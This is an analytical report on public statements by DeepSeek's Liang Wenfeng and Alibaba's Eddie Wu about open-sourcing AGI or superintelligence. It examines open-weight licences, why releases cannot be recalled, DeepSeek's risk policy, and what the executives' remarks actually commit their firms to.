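# Chinese AI leaders' public statements on open-sourcing AGI or superintelligence

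## What "open" means and how to read a promise of openness

Since 2024, several heads of Chinese AI companies have said publicly that their firms will keep releasing their models openly. Some have said this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability across the board. The best-known statements come from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. Taken literally, they mean that anyone with enough hardware could one day download, run and alter such a system without asking the company that built it. How literally to take them depends on what the speakers mean by "open" and whether they are predicting, planning or promising.

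The leaders quoted in later sections run eight companies. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University, count all eight among China's developers of open models, though some came to it late:

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and had by November 2026 raised 105.5 billion yuan, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL as lead investors, according to 钛媒体 (TMTPost), in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*.
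- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, is also China's leading cloud provider and makes the Qwen models.
- Moonshot, a start-up with money from Alibaba and Tencent among others, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University, has state as well as corporate backers, and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax is another start-up, whose current flagship, M4, came out in December 2026.
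- Baidu, the search company, kept its models closed until June 2025, when it released Ernie 4.5 openly.
- ByteDance owns TikTok and develops its own language and video models.
- Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat, builds models of its own and has invested in several of the start-ups above.

### Weights, source and service

A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a modest amount of code that runs them. A model is closed when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers type into the developer's app, or their software sends requests through an API (a paid interface to the model), and they receive only the answers. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model independently and retrain it for other purposes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)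 mentions gated downloads and researcher-only access, which fall between the two.

Open source in the strict sense requires more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete source code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must describe it, including where it came from and how they filtered it. Few commercial models meet this definition. In slides on the definition, the OSPO Alliance (2025) listed OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit labs, as models that qualify, and Meta's Llama and the French firm Mistral's Mixtral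 as commercial models that do not.

When Chinese executives say *kaiyuan* (开源, literally "open source"), they nearly always mean open weights. In a guide to how its models work, DeepSeek describes itself as a team "dedicated to exploring AGI" and "adhering to an open-source approach", yet its models would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

DeepSeek V4, released on 24 April 2026, is a good example of what a downloader gets. DeepSeek (2026) distributes the weights and code under the MIT licence through public repositories such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and outlines the architecture in the model card. It does not release the training data, or even a list of it, and describes the data too broadly for anyone to rebuild V4. It says the main training phase used public material from the internet and datasets licensed from unnamed third parties. For the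 later phase, it mentions question-and-answer pairs produced by its researchers, a small portion of which may be based on what users have typed.

Anyone who downloads the model also needs hardware that can run it. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill about 1.6 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many people will therefore use an open model through a company's servers, and the practical difference openness makes for them is that the company need not be the developer. Huawei, for instance, markets DeepSeek models as part of its cloud service in South Africa, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. DeepSeek also sells API access to V4, under separate terms of service.

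### What the MIT licence grants

The MIT licence, as worded on the Open Source Initiative's page *The MIT License*, lets anyone "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies free of charge. The one condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. The copyright holder gives no warranty and accepts no liability. A company may therefore retrain V4, rename it and sell the result as a closed product. Hugging Face notes in its summary of the licence that modified versions may be distributed "under different terms and without source code".

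Licence terms vary among models that their makers call open. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Apache 2.0, which Alibaba chose for Qwen3, includes a patent grant and the MIT licence does not. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. In 2024, Alibaba limited two sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, which it released that December. Both firms loosened their terms in 2025, but either could tighten them again for its next model and still call it open.

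### Why a firm cannot take back a release

The MIT license has no expiry date and no clause for withdrawing permission, but the main obstacle to recalling a released model is practical. A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer has none of them over a downloaded copy.

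In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a "wholesale rollback" of existing copies is impossible and that developers cannot guarantee that users will install a fix. Developers can watermark weights to recognise copies later, but this does not let them retrieve the copies, and users can defeat the watermark with some effort.

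None of this applies to a model that is still on the firm's own servers. V4 will stay available whatever DeepSeek decides next, but its licence does not oblige DeepSeek to publish a successor. A leader's statements about openness therefore matter for the models the firm has yet to release.

Permanence also gives a firm a reason to hesitate, presumably a stronger one the more capable the model is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. DeepSeek acted on similar reasoning when it published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company restated its commitment to open weights but, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), ruled out publishing the weights of a model that reaches the global frontier in a specified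 risk area, such as cyberattacks, without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. It also promised to test models intended for open release with its own service's safeguards removed, since downloaders would run them without those safeguards.

The next day the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, as 观察者网 (Guancha) noted in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). DeepSeek may not have dropped the policy, but the removal shows that a company can withdraw a statement about future releases more easily than the releases themselves.

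### Five questions to ask of a statement

1. Who is speaking, and with what authority? A founder who controls the firm can decide on a release. A hired executive answers to a board, and a research lead may only be voicing a hope.
2. Which models does the statement cover: all of them, the flagship (the most capable model the firm offers at the time), or a future AGI?
3. How far ahead does it reach?
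4. What conditions does it carry, and who judges whether they hold?
5. What would breaking it cost the firm?

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chief executive of a large AI company tells a conference, "We will always support open source." The speaker has authority, at least while in office, but the statement doesn't specify which models it covers. "Support" doesn't strictly require releasing any model, since the company could contribute code to someone else's project. More plausibly, it would keep publishing its smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Without contradicting that statement, a company with a similar range could release models small enough to run on a phone every few months and keep its largest model on its own servers.

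"Always" adds very little to the sentence, though it sounds like the strongest word, because a commitment this vague is easy to keep forever. Someone interested in AGI would also want to know whether the speaker had AGI in mind and who would decide that a model counted as AGI.

The invented sentence sounds firmer than DeepSeek's policy only because it states no conditions. Executives who speak without qualification are usually leaving out the limits set by law, safety and the firm's finances, and would not claim to override them.

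Stated conditions at least let outsiders see when a company might withhold a model, but someone has to judge whether those conditions are met. At DeepSeek, an internal committee must approve the open release of any model that matches or exceeds the strongest existing open-weight model in a risk area, according to Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The committee has at least seven members, from management, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need.

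A company could break the invented promise with little consequence, because nobody could show that it had. Breaking a clearer promise would do it more harm. Open releases earn a lab credibility among researchers, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe, and attract users whom the firm hopes to steer towards paid services. A firm that closed its best model after a specific pledge would risk losing some of both. It might still do so if the market changed, as Baidu's reversal in the other direction suggests. Baidu's chief executive had been among the strongest advocates of proprietary models in China before the company released Ernie 4.5 openly, a change that the Stanford group links to competitive pressure.

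By contrast, a second invented sentence reads, "Until at least 2030, we will publish the weights of our most capable model under the MIT licence within six months of selling access to it." A company that kept its best model closed would visibly break this promise.

### Forecast, intention, promise and duty

Even a precise statement about openness can be a forecast, an intention or a promise. "AGI will be open" may be a forecast. The speaker expects it to happen, perhaps because some rival will publish if this firm does not, and is wrong if it never happens. "We plan to open our AGI" states the firm's current intention, which it can later change without having lied. With "We promise the developers who build on our models that we will open it", the firm invites particular people to rely on it, and they can fairly complain if it lets them down. English "will" and Chinese *hui* (会) can each carry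 any of these senses, so it is often unclear from a short quotation which one the speaker meant. It helps to know what the interviewer had asked and whether the firm repeated the line in its own documents.

A firm has a legally enforceable duty only if someone outside it can get a court or regulator to make it act or pay. Such a duty can come from a source such as a statute or a contract to deliver weights to a customer, but rarely from an interview or a conference speech. The MIT licence has legal force only over what the firm has already published. If DeepSeek sued a user for copying V4, the user could cite the licence as a defence, but couldn't use it to sue DeepSeek for declining to release another model.

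A company policy is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. The company writes it, interprets it and can amend it. Liu therefore doubts that AI firms will strictly carry out their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. A pledge to stay open has the same weakness, because the firm that made it also decides whether it still applies.

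## Liang Wenfeng's case for keeping DeepSeek open

Liang rarely gives interviews, and his case for openness comes from three conversations. Two were interviews with Waves (暗涌), a business publication under the Chinese news site 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. The third was a private meeting with investors in May 2026, which outsiders know mainly from a transcript that leaked two months later. That transcript contains his most direct remark about DeepSeek's strongest model, but it is the least reliable of the three sources.

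### May 2023: sharing "most" results

Liang spoke to Waves in 2023, soon after DeepSeek got its name and first team. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was paying for research, and he was looking for other funders. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, described the conversation as Liang's first public interview in more than a decade in business. When Yu asked whether DeepSeek would train a general model or one for a field such as finance, Liang answered, "We're going to do AGI."

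When Yu asked about the business model, Liang said, in the English translation, that DeepSeek could "share most of our training results publicly" and combine this with commercialisation. He hoped that even a small app could use large models cheaply, and did not want the technology to end up "in the hands of a few people and companies". He added that the big firms' models might come bundled with their own platforms, "while ours are open". Yu later asked Liang whether he thought he was doing something mad. Liang replied that logic does not explain everything, and gave the example of programmers who contribute code to open-source projects even when they are tired after a long day.

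Liang had founded both the lab and the fund behind it, so he had as much authority over DeepSeek's releases as anyone could, but he committed to little. "Training results" could mean weights or just a paper describing an experiment, and DeepSeek could share "most" of them while withholding its best model. He gave no date and introduced the idea as "what we are thinking now". His one condition was that sharing should work alongside making money, and he would judge whether it did. He could easily have dropped the plan, since the lab had barely begun and had no community of developers to disappoint. Liang named AGI as the goal in the same interview, but he did not say that DeepSeek would publish an AGI.

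### July 2024: "We will not change to closed source"

By the second interview, DeepSeek had more to lose. In May 2024 it had released V2, an open model so cheap to use that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview in full as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. The interviewer told Liang that DeepSeek seemed idealistic, like OpenAI in its early days, then said that OpenAI and Mistral had both gone from open to closed and asked whether DeepSeek would later do the same.

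"We will not change to closed source," Liang answered. His reason was that "having a strong technical ecosystem first is more important".

Other parts of the interview indicate what he meant by an ecosystem. He wanted other companies to build products for businesses and consumers on DeepSeek's technology, while DeepSeek concentrated on the models. He also thought China lacked the kind of community that had made Nvidia strong, in which many firms and engineers anticipate the next generation of technology and work on it together. He said many Chinese chip projects struggled because they had only second-hand information.

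The word "first" makes it unclear how long this reason would apply. A company that opens its models to build an ecosystem might have less need to do so once the ecosystem exists. Liang did not draw that conclusion, and he put no time limit on his answer.

He had given other reasons earlier in the interview, when Yu asked how DeepSeek could protect its position if rivals could quickly copy published inventions such as MLA, its new technique for reducing the memory a model uses. Liang replied that, with disruptive technologies, "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's protection was its team and the know-how they accumulated. The company lost nothing by publishing, he said, and researchers found it rewarding when others followed their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial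 one".

The July answer is the firmest of Liang's statements. He gave it on the record, without qualifying it with "most" or "now", in reply to a question about two companies that had changed course. If DeepSeek closed its models, people could quote it back at him. It is less clear which models the answer covers. Most listeners would take it to include the flagship, though Liang did not say so. ChinaTalk's introduction to the translation credits DeepSeek with a commitment to open-source all its models, which is more than Liang said in that exchange.

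Liang also does not mention AGI in this answer. Elsewhere in the interview he calls AGI DeepSeek's "ultimate goal", but he does not connect the two remarks, so reading them together as a promise to open-source AGI is an inference.

### The leaked transcript of May 2026

In May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising money from outsiders for the first time, Liang met investors to explain the company. The meeting lasted three hours and 44 minutes, according to Li and Wen's (2026) National Business Daily report, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* Liang talked for about two and a half hours and then took questions.

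Fragments of Liang's remarks at the investor meeting circulated in the industry for weeks. Late on 22 July, a Chinese outlet called "elsewhere" published 52 remarks from the meeting in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), warning that some wording might differ slightly from the original. A much longer file spread online the same night, and the business site Huxiu published it the next morning as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026).

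Huxiu acknowledged that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the file, which was dated 20 May, and that it had no recording to check the text against. Speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI system had tidied it without separating the speakers, so names, figures and phrasing could all be wrong.

Published accounts disagree on the name of the model in Liang's story about employees cheering when DeepSeek cut a model's price to a quarter. Huxiu's copy calls it "DDCP". iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a set of quotations from the same file, calls it "DCP" and says the letters stand for a computing technique. 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a looser summary, calls it DeepSeek V4. V4 is the most plausible, since DeepSeek had released it the month before.

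Another error could have reversed Liang's meaning. In Huxiu's copy, he says that "not open-sourcing" (不开源这个事) can count as a way of passing gains on to others. The version from elsewhere has "open-sourcing is passing on gains" (开源就是让利). The second reading must be right, or nearly so, because Liang goes on to say that this generosity makes employees proud and pleases society and other companies, which keeping a model closed would not do. Tencent Tech's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* also has "not open-sourcing", but this adds little support for that wording, because several of the Chinese versions probably come from a single text. They share whole sentences and errors like this one.

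An unnamed institution that invested in DeepSeek told Li and Wen that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. Fan and Li (2026) wrote in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the agency had not verified the posts and that DeepSeek had not immediately responded to questions. Feng (2026) also noted in the South China Morning Post that the company had not confirmed the document. However, Fan and Li separately reported that Liang had pledged in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open models while pursuing AGI.

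Liang therefore very likely made roughly these arguments. His exact words are much less certain, which is a problem when the question is whether he said "will" or "probably will".

The leak disrupted DeepSeek's next funding round, in which it was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. Investors had expected to sign within days when DeepSeek told some of them that it was suspending the deal, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang, according to Fan and Li's sources. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Liang was reportedly furious and also delayed plans for a stock-market listing. The suspension seems to have been temporary, because DeepSeek raised just over 50 billion yuan in its first round and had raised about twice that in total by November. Liang's reaction is weak evidence that the transcript is broadly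 accurate, since DeepSeek could have denied a forgery.

### Vision, monopoly and restraint

Liang began the meeting with the company's purpose. He said that DeepSeek had no performance targets and hardly any formal organisation, and that an unwritten vision of doing something useful for the world out of goodwill held it together. He insisted on openness because "this vision itself requires open source" (这个愿景本身就要求开源), and he said he could not organise people without the vision.

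He said Zhipu's openness felt "forced" (被迫), as if the company did not really want it, whereas openness was DeepSeek's original intention. (iFeng has 被追, "chased", presumably a misreading of a similar character.) Liang offered no evidence about Zhipu's motives, and he was describing a competitor to prospective investors in his own company. A company that publishes under pressure will probably stop when the pressure eases, and Liang was telling investors that DeepSeek was not such a company.

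His second reason was commercial, and he admitted that it sounded paradoxical. Open-sourcing a traditional software product could shrink its market from a few billion dollars a year to tens or hundreds of millions. But AI might eventually take up, say, a tenth of humanity's GDP, and he argued that nobody could keep that much for themselves. A company that tried would meet resistance, other people would find ways to stop it, and it would be left behind. It could settle for a small share and still make an enormous amount.

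Liang concluded that a company needs a way to limit its own gains. He described this as restraint, and openness was part of it. DeepSeek had also kept its prices below the profit-maximising level and had not tried to make money from the many users who arrived in early 2025.

Liang also thought restraint raised the odds of reaching AGI. Openness, he thought, gives employees a sense of achievement and keeps them together. According to Tencent Tech, he called a stable team DeepSeek's greatest and perhaps only core interest, and said that with one he would certainly achieve AGI. He also thought openness makes fewer enemies, and reportedly said he would gladly help even Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot do better. He preferred to improve his chances of building AGI rather than fight over his share of the proceeds, because AGI would be so valuable.

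The argument from the size of the market is the weaker of the two. If AI is too big for anyone to monopolise, a company with closed models cannot monopolise it either, and it could share the gains through low prices without publishing any weights. According to Li and Wen, Liang told the same investors that OpenAI and Google would probably go on overtaking each other, and both companies keep their best models closed. In 2023 he had worried that a few companies might control the technology, but in 2026 he argued that no company could, which makes openness less necessary as a protection against monopoly.

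Liang cited DeepSeek as proof that restraint works. He said a group of ordinary people had started with little money and few chips, and he could see no other explanation for their success. But DeepSeek was not a poor start-up. Yu reported in 2023 that High-Flyer had spent a billion yuan on a supercomputer with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at a time when at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 such processors. In 2024 Liang said that money had "never been the problem". Restraint may well have helped him recruit and keep researchers, but the chips must explain a good part of the rest of DeepSeek's success.

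Liang's argument that openness improves DeepSeek's odds of reaching AGI is more persuasive, since he knows his own employees, but it would no longer be a reason to publish models once the company had built AGI. The wish to be useful to people would remain. However, Liang said employees might each understand the unwritten vision differently, so it is hard to tell what that vision would require DeepSeek to do with a finished AGI.

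### "Our strongest model"

Liang's most direct statement about future releases is one sentence, and the published versions of it differ.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| iFeng, numbered quotation | "最强的模型可能也是会开源的" (our strongest model will probably be open-source too) |
| iFeng, heading above it | The strongest model will be open-source too |
| Huxiu, summary above the transcript | The strongest models in future will be open-source too |
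| Reuters, citing the state-owned outlet Yicai | DeepSeek is "likely to keep its most advanced models open-source" |

The numbered quotation is the closest to a transcript of what Liang said. The two firmer versions are editors' summaries that drop *keneng* (可能), which can mean anything from "possibly" to "probably". Huxiu's summary also adds "in future". Reuters, working from Yicai's report, kept the hedge.

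"Probably" is the safest reading of *keneng* in Liang's statement about opening the strongest model, which makes the statement a forecast of his own behaviour, or at most an intention. The hedge may not mean much, since he uses the word constantly, even about things he plainly believes, and said elsewhere that he nearly always leaves himself some room. But he did say that with a stable team DeepSeek would "certainly" (一定) achieve AGI, and he did not use that word about opening the strongest model.

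Liang said he was keeping DeepSeek open because he saw no benefit in making it closed-source. That reason may not last, because a benefit could appear later.

Liang said that the model DeepSeek published was the same one it deployed itself, and that the company would not open-source a slightly worse model while using a better one in its own deployment. He added that DeepSeek had offered its models openly throughout 2025 without seeing any conflict with its consumer service. He hoped competitors would run DeepSeek's models, and his only worry was that they would get some details wrong and end up with worse quality or higher costs.

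This statement is more specific than anything in the two interviews, and outsiders can partly test it by comparing the published model with DeepSeek's service. 机构调研记 paraphrases it as a promise not to keep a stronger model inside the company, but in the fuller versions Liang talks about the models DeepSeek deploys, and the surrounding sentences concern its service to customers. The statement therefore arguably doesn't cover a model used only by DeepSeek's own researchers, and Liang told the investors he wanted the next model to be useful to DeepSeek's own developers before anyone else. He also did not say how soon after launching a service DeepSeek would publish the weights.

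### What a promise about AGI would cover

Liang did describe the AGI that DeepSeek is trying to build. He compared progress to a staircase that starts from language models, with each step making use of the ones below it. Tencent Tech has the fullest version:

1. **Chain of thought** was the step for 2025. The model reasons through a problem before answering, which makes it more capable.
2. **Agents** are the step for 2026. The model carries out tasks as well as answering questions, so it can do a wider range of things.
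3. **Continual learning** comes next. Given full context and clear instructions, Liang said, AI already outperforms people. It cannot replace an employee, though, because an employee learns the job over a couple of months and a model needs someone to supply all the context.
4. **Self-iteration** would follow. A model that keeps learning could do everything people can do, including research, and so could develop its own successor. Liang called this a "singularity" but expected it to be gradual and perhaps slow.
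5. **Embodiment**, meaning AI in robots that do housework or care for the elderly, is the last step.

Liang argued that this order was the easiest because AI capable of self-iteration could help develop the robots, whereas a company that started with robots would have to do much more of the work by hand. He gave no dates, and said that nobody had yet found a good method for continual learning.

He did not formally define AGI or say at which step it arrives. But a system that can do everything people can do fits the usual meaning, so he seems to place AGI around continual learning and self-iteration, before robots. According to iFeng, he thought Chinese models might be able to substitute for foreign ones by the end of 2026, but added that this would not yet be AGI.

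A promise to publish AGI would therefore cover a system that can do AI research. Anyone who downloaded it and had enough chips could use it to work on a better system.

Continual learning would also make it less clear what DeepSeek had promised to publish. V4's published weights are fixed, so "the same model" has a clear meaning. If a future model kept updating its weights in use, the copy on DeepSeek's servers would start to differ from the published one on the day of release, and after a year of serving customers it might be considerably better. DeepSeek could publish new copies regularly, but those might contain things the model had learned from customers' private data. It could also publish only the original and truthfully say that both had started out the same. Liang's remarks in May don't make clear which he would do.

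Neither the leaked minutes nor the pledge Bloomberg reported contains a promise from Liang to open AGI itself. ChinaTalk fairly concluded from the minutes that he "seems to implicitly assume" that future systems, and eventually AGI, will be open, which is weaker than a promise. The pledge was to keep developing open models *while pursuing* AGI, and it does not cover what happens once AGI is achieved.

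There is little doubt about Liang's authority, although he told investors that he does not decide everything alone and pushes only for what the company agrees on. His statement covers DeepSeek's strongest model and the one it deploys, and it has no end date. He attached a commercial condition, that openness does no harm to the business as long as DeepSeek takes only a moderate profit, and he would judge whether that holds. He mentioned no safety condition, and according to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI did not come up once in four hours. The risk policy that DeepSeek published and then removed in December did include a safety condition, so either the company's position had changed in six months or it had always had an exception that Liang did not think worth mentioning to investors.

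Liang would not wrong the investors who heard his statement by going back on it. He was speaking to them in private, they might well profit if DeepSeek closed a valuable model, and he was not inviting developers to rely on him. By his own account, the danger of going back on it lies inside the company. If researchers stay at DeepSeek partly because it gives their work away, closing the best model could drive some of them out and threaten the one interest on which he says he cannot compromise. That gives him a reason to keep his word, though possibly a weaker one than before the funding round. He told the investors that employees now held substantial stock options, which had greatly reduced the risk of their leaving. The options also give those employees a financial stake in whatever DeepSeek sells.

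## Eddie Wu's case for open models on the way to superintelligence

Eddie Wu presents openness as a business strategy for Alibaba, which sells cloud computing. He became the company's chief executive in September 2023, and in February 2025 he said that AGI was now its "primary objective" (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*). The same month, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. On 24 September, Wu raised the goal to superintelligence in a keynote at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) described Alibaba as the first established Chinese tech giant to explicitly invoke AGI and superintelligence.

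### Three stages, with AGI on the way

The fullest English version of the speech is the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Wu defined AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" and said that achieving it "now appears inevitable". He called AGI a beginning because he expected AI to keep improving after it matched people. He said AGI would free people from 80% of their routine work, while ASI would surpass human cognition, improve itself and solve problems that people have not solved, in fields from medicine to interstellar travel.

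In the first of Wu's three stages, "emergence of intelligence", AI learns from humans. The internet had turned almost all human knowledge into digital text, and models trained on it learned to converse, work out what people want and reason in several steps. Wu cited AI's ability to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence that this stage had largely succeeded.

Wu said AI was now in the second stage, "autonomous action", which it reaches by learning to use tools. A person sets a goal, and the model breaks it into tasks and operates software or physical devices to carry them out. Wu said agents were still mostly doing short, standardised jobs. To do longer ones, they would need to write and test their own code, as a team of engineers does. He called better coding a necessary step towards AGI.

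The third stage is "self-iteration", in which AI surpasses humans, and Wu gave two requirements for it. The first is raw data from the physical world. A car company planning next year's model relies on customer surveys and internal discussion, which Wu regarded as second-hand information. He argued that an AI with access to all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a far better car. The second is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their data and redesign their own architecture, and every interaction would adjust their parameters. Early ASI would emerge from many such cycles.

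Wu's stages resemble the staircase Liang described to investors eight months later, but Liang put robots last, whereas Wu thought AI needed direct contact with the physical world before it could surpass people. Wu did not discuss how this need is in tension with open models, since a company that runs a downloaded copy on its own machines need not send any data back to Alibaba.

In the keynote, Wu does not say at which stage AGI arrives. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that he named the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. It also reports him as saying that the industry was entering the second stage and that AGI was already a reality. By that standard, a firm could claim to have open-sourced AGI by publishing a model that uses tools well. A promise to open-source AGI would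 then commit Alibaba to little, and readers could learn much about the future only from a promise to open-source ASI.

### "LLM era" or "ASI era"?

Wu's case for openness started from a prediction that large language models (LLMs) would replace operating systems such as Windows as the link between users, software and computing power. He expected people to program in ordinary language and agents to replace most commercial software. He called today's use of models through APIs "only a primitive stage", like the time when everyone shared one mainframe computer through a terminal. He said API access handled privacy poorly and lacked long-term memory. He expected future models to run on every kind of device and keep learning there.

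Wu said Alibaba had therefore made a "strategic choice" to make Qwen open and try to turn it into "the 'Android' of the AI era". He predicted that open models would create far more value and reach far more uses than closed ones. He said Alibaba's commitment to open source was meant to support developers and explore applications with them.

Reports differ on which period this prediction covers. In the Geopolitechs transcript, Wu says "the LLM era". GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025), a short news item from the same day, quotes "the ASI era" instead, which would make the prediction a claim about superintelligence.

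"LLM era" is more likely to be the correct wording. GMT8 Press uses the other phrase only in a paraphrase, and KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) gives the slogan as "the Android of the LLM era". The structure of the speech also supports this reading. Wu talks about openness in the part about operating systems, and he doesn't mention open models when he turns to life after ASI near the end.

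Both English versions may be inexact. In a second item, GMT8 Press quotes Wu as saying that large models will *not* replace systems like Windows or Linux, but in the transcript he says that a platform of large models "will replace today's OS". A shorter translation, which ChinaTalk published with Afra Wang's essay *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, omits the comparison between open and closed models. Very little evidence supports the claim that Wu expected open models to win in an age of superintelligence.

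### How the Android of AI would make money

Google publishes the core of Android, its phone operating system, for anyone to use. Phone makers adopted it because it was free and good, app developers followed the users, and Google earns money from advertising and from its app store. Wu's plan for Qwen has a similar chain:

1. **Alibaba gives the models away.** By September 2025 it had released more than 300, in many sizes, so that developers could find one to fit a phone or a data centre.
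2. **Developers build on them.** Wu counted over 600 million downloads and 170,000 derivative models, meaning versions that others had adapted. He expected the number of potential developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions once people could program in plain language.
3. **What they build needs computing power.** Wu imagined each person with dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock, perhaps using the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the chips that run AI.
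4. **Many of them rent it from Alibaba.** He thought the world might have room for only five or six "super AI clouds", and he intended Alibaba Cloud to be one.

The last step was already bringing in some business. The news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) reported that, besides customers who pay for API calls, many companies run open Qwen models on servers they rent from Alibaba Cloud. KrASIA cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Alibaba had 35.8% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, more than the next three companies combined. KrASIA also credits the open models with helping to raise cloud revenue, which grew 26% in a year. They probably helped, but the figure does not separate customers who came for open models from those who would have rented servers anyway.

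The comparison with Android is weakest at the last step. Google can require phone makers that want its app store to accept its other terms. Qwen3's Apache licence doesn't tie anyone to Alibaba Cloud, so Alibaba has to win customers on price, convenience or knowledge of its own models.

Android is also less open than the slogan suggests, since Google's app store, maps and many other services on Android phones are closed. An "Android of the AI era" could therefore consist of free models that nearly everyone builds on and a better closed model available only from Alibaba, though Wu didn't propose this.

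His two predictions also have different implications for open weights. Running models on every device would favour open weights, since somebody has to distribute the models. But Wu also said that clouds would generate and deliver the vast majority of AI capability as tokens, the small units of text that models process and providers charge for. He called tokens "the electricity of the future". Perhaps small models would run on devices and call on large ones in the cloud, in which case only the small models would have to be available to download.

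### Business plan or belief?

Irene Zhang, an editor of ChinaTalk, told NBC News that Wu's vision of AGI and ASI was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". The future he forecasts would require enormous amounts of cloud computing, and Alibaba runs China's largest cloud. She called the company's commercial strategy and its public views on superintelligence "symbiotic". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agreed, saying "in reality, they're selling cloud services".

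Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9% during the day of the speech, to their highest level since October 2021, KrASIA noted. ChinaTalk's introduction to Wang's essay says that Wu seemed sincere, but that the share price was probably the main reason for the company's change of tone.

Wang, a researcher on Chinese technology, makes the best case that the speech was more than a sales pitch. Wu was a member of Alibaba's founding group and rarely spoke in public. In 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised them. Large Chinese technology companies had since kept to cautious talk about compliance and useful applications. Alibaba could have continued in that style if it only wanted to sell cloud services, but Wu gave a whole speech about machines that surpass people. Wang read this as a sign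 that big Chinese firms were starting to form grand visions of their own. She did not think this ambition was widespread, since the founders and researchers she had met in China that summer were still waiting to follow Silicon Valley's next breakthrough.

Both readings can be true, since Wu may believe a story that also suits his company. Alibaba has spent as if it believes the story too. Its capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 was 67.7 billion yuan, 75% more than a year earlier, according to *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026), a column in 钛媒体 (TMTPost). Spending that much shows that Alibaba is confident demand for computing will grow, but a company could be confident of that without expecting superintelligence.

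Wang's argument is relevant to whether Wu takes ASI seriously, but it gives no reason to think he would release an ASI openly. Zhang's reading is more useful on that question. It is partly reassuring, because a company that profits from open models is more likely to keep publishing them than one that does so only out of kindness. But it also implies that Alibaba's openness depends on continued benefits to its cloud business, and it is unclear whether those benefits would continue at AGI.

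### A forecast and a strategy, with no promise of ASI

Wu never said that Alibaba would publish an ASI. He predicted that open models would create more value, which could happen even if Alibaba closed all of its own. When he spoke of Qwen's open path, he was describing a strategy the company had already chosen. Alibaba (2025) came closest to a promise in its own account of the conference, where it wrote, "We remain committed to open-sourcing Qwen".

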